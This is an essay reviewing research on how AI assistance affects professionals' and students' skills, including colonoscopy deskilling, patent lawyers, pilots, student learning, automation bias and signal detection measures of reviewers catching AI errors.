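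The clearest sign of lasting learning at work comes from customer support. *Generative AI at Work* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 support agents at a firm that was gradually introducing an AI assistant. The assistant, trained on the messages of the firm's best agents, suggested replies during live chats. *When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI and human skill, reports that agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour. The least skilled gained 30%, while the most skilled became only a little faster and their quality slipped slightly. When the system went down, agents who had been using it kept part of their gains.

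People seem to have learned from this assistant even though it withheld nothing. Tsipursky (2026), in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, suggests that support agents get feedback that a pupil copying a solution does not. They can revise the suggested reply, see how the customer reacts and handle the next case. The agents also used the assistant for months, whereas the programmers had half an hour. However, the outages were not a planned test, and the firm did not introduce the assistant at random. Resolving more issues per hour also doesn't show that an agent can tell when a suggested reply is wrong.

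### Lawyers who corrected drafts without AI

*Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that followed 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms for three months and tested them on something close to checking. According to the trial's public registration, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025), about two thirds of the lawyers would use a specialised AI tool in their daily work and in the tests, while the others would work as usual.

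Nordqvist (2026), in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*, reports that lawyers wrote better drafts with the tool, by 0.34 standard deviations after ten days and 0.38 after ninety, as judged by independent attorneys who did not know who had used AI. At the end of the three months, the lawyers also had to redline a draft (mark corrections on someone else's document) without AI. Those who had spent the three months with the tool did better than the others by 0.32 standard deviations, according to the newsletter The Signal.

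The advantage came from senior lawyers, who gained 0.45. Lawyers with less than seven years' experience showed no average gain, and their scores spread out in both directions. Autor warned young professionals about an "illusion of competence" in an interview for *The economist behind the 'China shock' says AI is a paradoxical 'skill-disequalizer'* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

The evidence about junior lawyers is very thin. Only 24 of them did the redlining test, and seven of those had worked without the tool, according to a summary on a Korean programming forum, *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026). The margin of error is therefore roughly plus or minus 0.9 standard deviations, so the trial could have missed a gain as large as the seniors', or an equally large loss. About a third of all the lawyers dropped out before the end. Google paid for the trial and supplied the tool.

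The seniors' result is still the best evidence that professionals can use AI for months and get better at correcting documents without it. They may have improved because the tool changed what they practised. A lawyer whose assistant writes the first draft spends more of her day reading and correcting, which are the skills redlining requires. This would fit the principle that practice helps most when the test requires the same mental operations. Juniors may learn little from correcting drafts because they don't yet know enough to see what is wrong. The trial did not test these explanations. A better redline also doesn't prove that a lawyer found more errors, because raters were to judge broad qualities such as clarity, completeness and technical accuracy, according to the trial's registration.

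### The missing trial

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned working programmers to an answer-withholding assistant and later tested them without it. Shen and Tamkin mention ChatGPT's study mode and Claude Code's Learning style as tools that can support the effort that learning requires, but their experiment included neither. Riva and colleagues, whose search ended in October 2026, list hints and attempt-first designs among the ideas that still need testing in workplaces. Medicine may be further ahead, since senior doctors have long trained residents by questioning them and an AI tutor could do the same.

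The closest attempt in programming is *Prompt Coach* (2026), in which 15 professional developers who already used AI coding assistants at work spent an hour with a tutor that guided them with Socratic questions. The tutor taught them to write better instructions for an AI, which may improve the code they get back but does not give them practice at finding faults in it. The study also had no comparison group.

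Riva and colleagues, like Trattner, propose comparing assistants that withhold answers both with no AI and with assistants that give solutions. They add that saving time should not be counted as making up for a failure to learn.

### Which student findings apply to professionals

*Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026), an experiment with university students, argues that students can stand in for people early in their careers, who also have to learn unfamiliar technical material quickly and apply it under time pressure. This is reasonable for trainees. The Trio experiment extends one student finding to veterans: people who let an AI do something new for them learn less about it. Professionals meet new libraries, regulations and drugs throughout their careers, so even someone with twenty years' experience faces this risk.

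There is much less reason to think that full answers damage skills people already have. Support agents kept some of their gains during outages, and senior lawyers corrected drafts better after three months with a tool that wrote drafts for them. An assistant that gave only hints might even have helped the lawyers less, because it would have left them fewer finished drafts to correct. The expertise reversal effect also supports this view, since experts gain little from guidance through a method they know. Riva and colleagues recommend requiring a first attempt where people are still building competence, and warn that elsewhere the rule may only slow the work down. But none of these experiments lasted longer than several months, so they could have missed a slow decline like the one some hospital colonoscopy records suggest.

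Deadlines probably make hints less useful at work than at school. The Turkish pupils had a timetabled lesson for practice, whereas employees would have to take time from their work. *Generative AI & Changing Work* (2025), a review of how practitioners use these tools, describes people who felt strong pressure to deliver projects faster with AI and believed this was eroding their knowledge and skills. One programmer in the Trio experiment wrote that he had wanted to understand the library much better than the time limit allowed. A learning mode does not give workers more time. Goedecke suggests that engineers may eventually have to spend about a fifth of their hours studying their own code, much as doctors attend courses.

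The freedom to use another tool is an even bigger obstacle for professionals than for pupils. In a pilot by Shen and Tamkin, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In a second pilot with stricter warnings, about 25% still did. Participants complied only after the researchers moved to a different recruitment platform, where they could check screen recordings. These were paid participants in a session of about an hour, with no customer waiting for the code. A company that wanted its developers to stay in a learning mode all year would have to block other AI tools or watch their screens.

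## Records of skill from hospitals, cockpits, offices and schools

Clinics and schools keep records that cover more people or longer periods than most experiments, and researchers have tested airline pilots after years of flying with automation. These sources offer some evidence that experienced professionals get worse at working unaided, and more evidence that students fail to learn. None of the people studied used an assistant designed to withhold answers, so the evidence can show how serious the problem is but not whether withholding answers would solve it.

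### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

In a colonoscopy, a doctor moves a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Late in 2021, four Polish clinics installed an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen. As part of a trial, it came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies from the three months before the system was installed with those the same doctors performed in the following three months on days when the system was off.

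The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of almost 28 years' experience. Before they started using AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. After they started using it, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without it, a fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

This is closer to a test of oversight than most unaided tests. A doctor supervising a polyp detector has to notice growths it fails to mark, which takes the same kind of searching as working without it.

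Three months is probably too short for the doctors to forget what an adenoma looks like, especially as they still did nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI. A change in attention is more plausible. In Lenharo (2026), *Is AI ruining our skills?*, a *Nature* news article, Budzyń and colleagues suggest that constant exposure to AI can make clinicians less motivated and less focused when they work without it. If so, the doctors still had their skill but were using less of it, and more practice might not help.

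### What else could explain the fall

Every clinic in the comparison got the AI, so anything else that changed between autumn and winter could also have lowered the detection rate. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which should lower the rate, but more of them were men, which should raise it. After Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age, sex and alarm symptoms such as bleeding, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower in the second period. But they could not adjust for unrecorded differences, and they did not know why more than a third of the patients had come in.

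The doctors were also busier after the AI arrived. The analysis includes 795 colonoscopies from before its arrival and 1,382 from afterwards, with and without AI, even though the researchers left out the first 100 at each clinic after the AI was introduced. Tired or hurried doctors might miss more adenomas whether or not they had ever used AI.

It is also unclear how much the missed growths mattered. In both periods, doctors found about six advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, per hundred colonoscopies. They found six cancers in the first period and eight in the second. These numbers show no sign of a dangerous loss of skill, but they are too small to rule one out.

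In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) classes the Polish result as a "signal", meaning a finding from a single study or a weak design that needs confirmation. Replying to critics in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in December 2025, Budzyń and two colleagues called their own work hypothesis-generating and asked for better studies to determine whether the effect is real. If it is, they added, some trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI, because doctors who also used AI might have performed worse than usual in the comparison group without it.

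In one of the critical letters, printed under the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that the doctors may have reallocated their skill. When software helps look for polyps, a doctor can give more attention to exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do about a growth. Van de Sande and colleagues think this is harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the software fails or misleads them. But nobody has shown that the Polish doctors improved at anything else. In another letter in the same correspondence, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov fear that doctors are starting to look for the software's markings instead of polyps. They cite an eye-tracking study by Troya and colleagues, in which doctors' eyes travelled less across the screen when AI was helping.

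That would be a problem for oversight even if AI made colonoscopy better overall. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said that people expect a human to oversee AI decisions, but that this oversight is less reassuring if experts are putting less effort into their own decisions.

### A Norwegian follow-up

The best follow-up so far, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of five millimetres or more.

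| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After losing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with more than 1,000 previous colonoscopies | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 previous colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI. They seem to have kept some of that gain after losing it, but the remaining gain disappeared once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients. The experienced doctors barely changed. Their odds of finding a polyp after losing AI were 0.93 times what they had been before, with a 95% interval from 0.76 to 1.12. A small loss is therefore possible, but one as large as the main Polish estimate (0.69) is unlikely.

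Both results can be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so doctors may become less watchful while they have AI and recover once it is gone. Pedersen and colleagues favour this explanation. The Norwegian count also left out polyps under five millimetres, which may be the ones the Polish doctors were missing. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegians may never have come to depend on AI. They found no more polyps with it than without it, and Pedersen and colleagues suspect that some of them disliked the software.

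In a third study, Okumura and colleagues found no decline in detection without AI over three years. Pedersen and colleagues warn that doctors may improve over that long anyway, which could hide a loss of skill.

These studies provide little evidence about doctors who learn colonoscopy with AI from the start. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, a 2026 meta-analysis of five trials, found that AI helps trainees and less-experienced endoscopists while they are using it. It identifies their later performance without AI as the priority for future research.

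### What pilots forget

Airline pilots have worked with automation for decades, and on most flights they fly by hand for only a few minutes. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator, varied how much automation they could use, and asked what they were thinking about as they flew.

The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that automation normally does for them. Without a map display, some lost track of the aircraft's position or the next navigational step, and some failed to recognise that an instrument had broken. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks. Casner and colleagues conclude that keeping such skills may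 depend on how actively pilots supervise the automation.

Spotting a failed instrument is a verification task, so the pilots were weakest at some of the skills that oversight most needs. But the experiment had only 16 pilots and no record of how well they had done the same tasks years earlier, so some may never have been good at them.

Manual control can suffer too. In *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016), 126 airline pilots flew a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make fewer landings, flew less precisely than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted precision better than total experience did.

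*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) pooled results from 53 articles on how skills decline without practice. People lost almost nothing immediately after training but about 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year without practice, which would put a typical person at about the 8th percentile of the original group. Skills declined more on mental tasks than on physical ones, and more on tasks that demand accuracy than on those that demand speed, which fits the pilots' difficulties in the 747 simulator. This pattern is also a concern for people who check contracts or code, since their work is mental and demands accuracy.

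However, performance declined less on realistic tasks than on artificial ones, and people who stop practising soon after training may forget faster than people who have done a job for twenty years. Most professionals who use AI also still do part of the work themselves. The 1.4 standard deviation loss is therefore a poor estimate of what an experienced lawyer would lose, but the pattern across tasks suggests which of her skills to monitor.

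### Scheduled practice without automation

Aviation's main remedy is to have pilots sometimes fly without the automation. In January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration issued a safety alert, *Manual Flight Operations*, warning that continuous use of automatic flight systems could weaken pilots' ability to recover an aircraft quickly from a dangerous state. The alert encouraged airlines to include hand-flying in training and to let pilots practise it on ordinary flights when the workload is low. European regulators issued similar advice that year.

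The alert was only advice, but American rules require some of this practice. In simulator training, airline pilots must fly departures and arrivals by hand and cope with the loss of reliable airspeed readings.

Scheduled practice and withholding answers during live work burden different people. An airline pays for the simulator and the pilot's time, and no passengers are on board. A pilot who practices on a real flight can choose a quiet moment, with a colleague watching. An assistant that withholds answers delays each piece of work, so a customer waits longer or an employee stays late. The employee can usually avoid this by switching the mode off, an option pilots don't have with compulsory training.

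Hospitals have a harder choice, because an examination without AI may harm the patient. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by about eight percentage points. If ordinary practice matches those trials, a clinic that examined a hundred patients without AI would find adenomas in about eight fewer of them. Studies outside randomised trials have often found no such benefit, so the harm may be much smaller. Doctors could avoid it altogether by practising on recorded examinations.

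The two remedies also exercise different skills. Hints often show users where to look, whereas a pilot who flies without automation has to decide what to do next. The pilots in the 747 simulator had more trouble with these decisions than with the controls. But practice without automation can leave out the thinking too. A pilot who disconnects the autopilot but keeps the map on the screen doesn't practice working out where the aircraft is.

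For hospitals, van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled practice without AI, in routine work or simulation, and separate measurements of doctors' performance with and without it. The Polish results suggest that such practice may not be enough to preserve skill. Those doctors already worked without AI nearly half the time, and their detection rate still seems to have fallen. If AI caused the fall, that unaided work did not prevent it.

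The doctors may have lacked feedback. A doctor who overlooks an adenoma usually hears nothing more about it, but an instructor can show a pilot an error straight after a simulator session. An employer could provide similar feedback by giving staff old cases with known answers and going over their mistakes afterwards. The evidence from aviation doesn't show how much practice is enough in other jobs, because long-haul and short-haul pilots differ in other ways besides practice and the regulators' advice is based partly on expert judgement.

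### Accountants, and what workers report

Office work has few measures as clear as an adenoma detection rate. Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues found a natural test among accountants who had relied for more than a decade on an automated system that did not use AI. When the system was taken away, the accountants had forgotten how to do several routine tasks, according to Lenharo. This looks more like real deskilling than the Polish result does, because the accountants had years to forget and lacked the knowledge when they needed it. But it is a single case, so it does not show how often this happens or how large the loss usually is.

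Surveys are more common, but they measure what people believe about themselves. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee, Sarkar and colleagues surveyed 319 knowledge workers about 936 occasions when they had used generative AI at work. People who trusted the AI more reported less critical thinking, while people with more confidence in their own ability reported more. Respondents also said they spent more of their effort verifying and adapting what the AI produced. The survey didn't test their skills, so it doesn't show whether those who reported less critical thinking had become worse at it.

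Lenharo cites a 2026 survey of American health-care workers in which 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians were concerned about losing skills by relying too much on AI. This concern might lead people to accept scheduled practice, but it is poor evidence that skills have declined, because professionals may misjudge their own skill as badly as learners do.

### Word problems and graph problems

The records on students are far larger than those on doctors or accountants. They mainly concern never-skilling, the failure to acquire a skill at all, because students are learning most of the material for the first time.

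In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) used ten years of data from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. They could not see who used AI, so they compared word problems with graph problems. A student can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy back the answer, but a graph problem requires reading and moving a plot on the screen. If AI was changing how students worked, the change should have appeared mostly in word problems.

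Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems. It fell by 31% in high school and 9% in middle school, but the change was too small to detect in fifth grade, where children probably have less freedom to use AI. In a separate placement test, college students got faster at word problems only when they were unsupervised. A general improvement in mathematics would have made them faster in both settings, so AI use is by far the most likely explanation.

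To measure what students knew, Rismanchian and colleagues used questions that the placement test had assigned at random. Under supervision, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems, which would lower a 60% success rate to about 53%. Without supervision, the odds rose by 85%.

Rismanchian and colleagues consider this reversal very hard to explain without AI. The reversal is strong evidence that students use AI on unsupervised tests, but weaker evidence that AI caused the loss of knowledge. If students' reading had been getting worse for some other reason, they would do worse on supervised word problems and could still use a chatbot to do better on unsupervised ones.

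The supervised result is also fragile. It comes from 6,698 answers, and the 95% interval for the fall in the odds runs from 2% to 44%. When the researchers modelled the change as a single drop after ChatGPT's release instead of a gradual decline, it just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The study-time data and the placement test cover different students, so nobody can check whether those who copied homework were the ones who gave wrong answers. Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS.

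### Homework and exams in a Chinese county

*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) has better data on individuals. It combines 30 months of homework and exam records for 26,811 secondary students in a county in central China with a survey asking when each student started using generative AI. About 80% had started by June 2025. The study compares how these students' results changed after they started with how results changed over the same months for students who never used AI. Before the first group started, the two groups' results were nearly identical and moved in parallel.

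Six months after students began using AI, their homework scores had risen by 18% of the average score and they spent 45 minutes on an assignment instead of 64, but their scores in monthly exams without AI had fallen by 20%. Strömberg and colleagues report the exam decline as 1.4 standard deviations, but they averaged each student's marks over seven to nine subjects, which narrows the spread between students. Measured against the spread of marks in a single subject, the decline is about half as large, which is still very large for education research.

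The loss is too large for ordinary bad luck or illness to explain, since only five students who were not using AI had a comparable fall over six months. But students chose when to start using AI, and a fall this large could also come from losing interest in school, which may lead someone to turn to AI and stop studying at the same time. Students also reported their own starting dates, in some cases more than two years later. Teachers told them to check when they had registered for each tool, but the researchers could not confirm that they did.

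Scores on the entrance exams for high school and college fell more slowly, over about two years. Strömberg and colleagues estimate the full loss at 24% for the high school exam and 18% for the college exam. This evidence is weaker because students take these exams only once or twice and the researchers had to use a different exam as the baseline.

The delay helps to distinguish never-skilling from deskilling. The monthly exams test recent lessons, while the entrance exams cover several years. Entrance-exam scores fell more slowly than monthly scores, and the loss grew as students covered more of the course with AI. If using AI had quickly erased what students already knew, both scores should have dropped at about the same rate. The students apparently kept much of what they had learned before and failed to learn what came next. A professional who starts using AI after twenty years in a job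 might likewise keep her old knowledge but learn little about new law or software, as the experienced programmers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment did with an unfamiliar library.

About 81% of the students who used AI finished their homework faster than the fastest students without it and got high marks, so they were probably copying. They account for most of the exam losses. Users who spent as long on homework as non-users had exam scores similar to theirs, and before they started using AI, their results had been no better than other users'. Contractor and Reyes found that undergraduates who worked in supervised sessions learned more with ordinary AI tools.

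An assistant that withheld answers might get some students to do the work instead of copying. But the Chinese students who kept working used tools that would have given them the answer, and perhaps they were more interested in the subject. The others could have asked for hints at any time, but most seem to have asked for the answer.

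## Catching AI errors at the moment of decision

A skilled reviewer can approve a faulty output because she missed the fault, or because she suspected it but decided that the AI was probably right. More practice should help her see faults, but it may not make her less willing to trust the AI. Signal detection theory offers a way to measure skill and trust separately.

### Skill and suspicion

When a reviewer flags an AI system's output as wrong, the flag counts as a hit in signal detection theory if the output is wrong and as a false alarm if it is correct. The theory assumes that each output leaves the reviewer with some degree of doubt. Wrong outputs usually raise more doubt than correct ones, but some errors look fine and some correct work looks odd. The reviewer flags an output when her doubt passes a threshold, called the criterion.

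Her sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the gap between the average doubt that wrong outputs raise and the average doubt that correct ones raise, measured in standard deviations. Researchers estimate it from her hit rate (H) and her false-alarm rate (F):

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Someone who flags outputs at random has equal hit and false-alarm rates, so their d′ is zero.

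Suppose that 20 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and a reviewer has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. She catches 16 errors and wrongly flags 49 correct outputs. Her d′ is 0.84 − (−1.64), or about 2.5. After some months the system seems reliable, so she wants stronger evidence before she flags an output. She can still tell correct outputs from wrong ones as well as before, but her hit rate has fallen to 40%. With the same d′, her false-alarm rate must now be about 0.3%.

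| | While she is wary | Once she trusts the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught, out of 20 | 16 | 8 |
| Correct outputs flagged, out of 980 | 49 | 3 |
| Share of her flags that are justified | 25% | 73% |
| Misses and false alarms together | 53 | 15 |

By most office standards she has improved, because she makes far fewer mistakes in total and is usually right when she objects. Being wary caught eight more errors but raised 46 more false alarms, so it is worthwhile only if a missed error does about six times as much harm as a needless check. That is surely true of a drug dose and probably not of a marketing email. A manager who counts only how often she delays good work will push her to trust the AI more.

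Extra skill makes up for some of this. If training raised her d′ to 3.0 and she still flagged only 0.3% of correct outputs, she would catch 12 errors, which is more than eight but fewer than the 16 she caught when she was less skilled and more suspicious. An assistant that withheld answers could therefore improve her skill as much as its designers hope and still leave her catching fewer errors than she did when she was more suspicious.

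The model also applies only if she reads each output. If she approves a batch without reading it, her d′ for that batch is zero, however much she knows.

### Rare errors and long watches

The better an AI system is, the rarer its errors, and people are bad at finding rare things. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an experiment in which people searching mock baggage scans missed four times as large a proportion of targets when 1% of bags contained one as when 50% did. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the same effect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts the rate of targets in actual cancer screening and baggage checks even lower, at well below 1%.

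A change of criterion explains part of this. People learn that "nothing there" is nearly always the right answer, and they start to give it sooner. A reviewer who has approved the last three hundred AI outputs in a row is in a similar position.

The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes several remedies that Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tried, including having two people search together and making people respond more slowly. Only one remedy helped people find more of the rare targets. It inserted short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right. It also produced more false alarms, as one would expect if it made people warier. Some answer-withholding designs only make the user wait, which resembles the slower responses that did not help. Planting known errors among a reviewer's cases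 and telling her afterwards which ones she missed is closer to what worked.

How long people have been watching also affects how much they miss. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a clock face for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour. Each jump was over in a moment, but *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a mammogram stays on the screen until the reader moves on. A draft contract does too, so a reviewer whose attention has drifted can look again if she notices the lapse.

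People who review AI outputs may often miss errors. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of displays, and tracked how often their minds wandered. They conclude that mind wandering is the main reason people miss rare targets. If the same holds for people who review AI outputs, many of their misses have little to do with skill, and shorter shifts might prevent more of them than a year of careful practice would.

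### Doctors who receive wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists each rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. The researchers had made 12 of the next 40 wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct rating, with group sizes from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

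| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the AI's suggestions were right, but when they were wrong, the veterans did more than twice as well as the beginners, though they still erred more than half the time. This is some of the better evidence that skill helps people catch AI errors, but it comes from only five veterans.

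The fall from 82.3% to 45.5% overstates the harm of bad advice. Every image came with a suggestion, so the figures compare bad advice with good advice, and nobody measured how these radiologists would have rated the same images without one. A wrong rating on the scale also doesn't always mean a missed cancer.

In a later experiment, radiologists' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) dropped from 71% to 39% when the AI failed to mark a cancer, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Eye-tracking showed that they also looked less at those cancers. The wrong advice may therefore lower d′ as well as shift the criterion, because a reader who looks less at a patch of tissue has less evidence about it.

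The fluent prose of language models might make their advice harder to resist. A 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. The researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations for a randomly chosen half of the physicians. These physicians scored 73.3% on a rubric for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7).

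That average includes the three cases with sound advice. If the errors did harm only where they appeared, the loss on the cases with errors was about twice as large. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT. Twenty hours of training did not protect them, although without an untrained group the trial cannot show whether it helped a little. This trial also compared bad advice with good advice rather than with no AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals that included a no-AI comparison and found that wrong advice lowered accuracy below what people achieved without AI.

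Doctors can make the same error as an AI without having followed it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports on 260 consultations between 13 Spanish family doctors and simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to every consultation but showed the doctor its possible diagnoses only in some, chosen at random. When the assistant was wrong, the doctor's leading diagnosis matched its error 55.8% of the time if the doctor could see the screen and 38.8% of the time if not. Doctors would therefore have made many of the shared errors anyway, because a case that misleads a model often misleads a person too. The 17-point difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09). Overall, the assistant helped. Doctors included the correct diagnosis among their top three 74.6% of the time with it and 62.3%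 without, though they took about 11% longer. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the assistant.

Shared errors weaken oversight in general, because a person checking an AI is most useful when their mistakes differ from the AI's. A doctor who learned medicine partly from the same textbooks and guidelines as the AI may find its wrong answers convincing.

Inexperience seems to make AI errors harder to catch in text as well as in images. Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, gave 21 clinicians real case notes, some with software that underlined possible signs of autism and suggested a diagnosis. When the suggestion was wrong, trainees were never right, while fully trained clinicians were right two thirds of the time. But only about half the clinicians saw a wrong suggestion, and only one each, so the two figures together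 rest on roughly ten decisions. Clinicians' confidence was high whether the software was right or wrong.

Wrong advice was very common in these experiments. Dratsch and colleagues made 12 of their 50 suggestions wrong, and in the Pakistani trial, half the suggestions given to one group were wrong. A system that errs less often can do more good than harm even if doctors usually follow its errors. Sánchez reviews a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women in which AI support raised the number of cancers found in breast screening from 5.0 to 6.4 per thousand and cut the reading workload by 44%. He considers the evidence that relying on AI harms performance much weaker than this evidence of benefit. In another trial outside the laboratory, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, the researchers could not tell notes by doctors with the chatbot from notes by doctors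 without it. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it does not show how the doctors would have handled a serious error.

Doctors also ignore good advice from AI. Sánchez cites a trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult cases and those without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. Any remedy for overreliance risks making doctors ignore good advice more often.

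### Making people think before they accept

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces cognitive forcing to medicine and aviation, where it takes the form of checklists and diagnostic "time-outs". Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos later applied it to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to swap the ingredient that contained the most carbohydrate for something similar in flavour. A simulated AI suggested swaps and gave reasons, but on a quarter of the meals it missed the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing a harmless ingredient.

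Some people saw the suggestion at once. Others had to click a button, wait 30 seconds, or give their own answer before seeing it. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to replace.

| | No AI | AI advice at once | AI advice with an obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals on which the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The obstacles cut the rate at which people followed a wrong suggestion from 64% to 48%, but they did not restore people's performance to what it was without the AI, and they did not improve results overall. The two rows together imply that, on meals where the AI was right, people chose correctly about 72% of the time when they got its advice at once and about 67% when they met an obstacle. This loss offset some of the gain on meals where the AI was wrong.

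If a rejected wrong suggestion counts as a hit and a rejected right one as a false alarm, these rates give a d′ of about 0.2 for advice given at once and about 0.5 with an obstacle. These estimates are rough because they use group averages, but they suggest that the obstacles made people a little better at telling good advice from bad, as well as more suspicious of all of it, although a d′ of 0.5 is still very poor.

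Buçinca and colleagues found no reliable difference among the three obstacles. Having to commit to an answer, which sounds like the most demanding, was not clearly more effective than a 30-second wait. The groups were so small that the researchers could have missed a moderate difference.

People found the versions with obstacles more complex. They did not like or trust them significantly less on average, but when the AI was wrong, they did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. The obstacles helped people who enjoy hard thinking more than people who do not. Such obstacles do not always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) mentions an experiment with 373 participants on the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who dislike hard thinking.

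Forcing can only bring out knowledge that a person already has. A trainee who cannot read a scan, for example, will not learn to read it by pausing for 30 seconds. Sánchez notes that gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic errors about as much as biased thinking does, and that training aimed only at bias has had inconsistent results.

### Evidence without a verdict

Another form of withholding is to show the evidence and leave the conclusion to the user. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried this on a pure verification task. An AI had supposedly filled in a table of facts from science news articles, such as where a study took place and what it found, and 162 members of the public marked each entry as correct or incorrect. About 30% of the entries were wrong. One group could consult the full article. Another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the entry, with no comment. The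 last group saw an explanation by a language model, which the researchers had instructed to justify the entry, although it sometimes disputed it instead.

Overall accuracy was similar, at 86%, 83% and 81%. But people with the AI explanation accepted 87% of the entries, far more than were correct, while people with the three paragraphs accepted only 65%. These averages are enough to estimate roughly how many errors each group caught.

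| What people could consult | Errors caught | Correct entries rejected | Seconds per correct judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full article | 74% | 9% | 46 |
| Three matching paragraphs | 81% | 16% | 33 |
| An AI explanation | 40% | 2% | 25 |

The d′ calculated from these rates is close to 2 in every group, so people could apparently tell right from wrong about equally well whatever they were shown. They became trusting when they read the AI explanation and wary when they read only the paragraphs. The imaginary reviewer changed in almost exactly the same way, but over months of good service rather than after reading a few sentences.

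The version without a verdict was much better for catching errors than the version with one, and it was faster than reading the whole article, but people using it also rejected about one in six correct entries. For the harder entries, which drew on several parts of an article, the full text may have been the safest choice, since three paragraphs can omit the relevant one. The participants had no stake in the table, and Irons and colleagues expect that professional curators might trust the explanations less.

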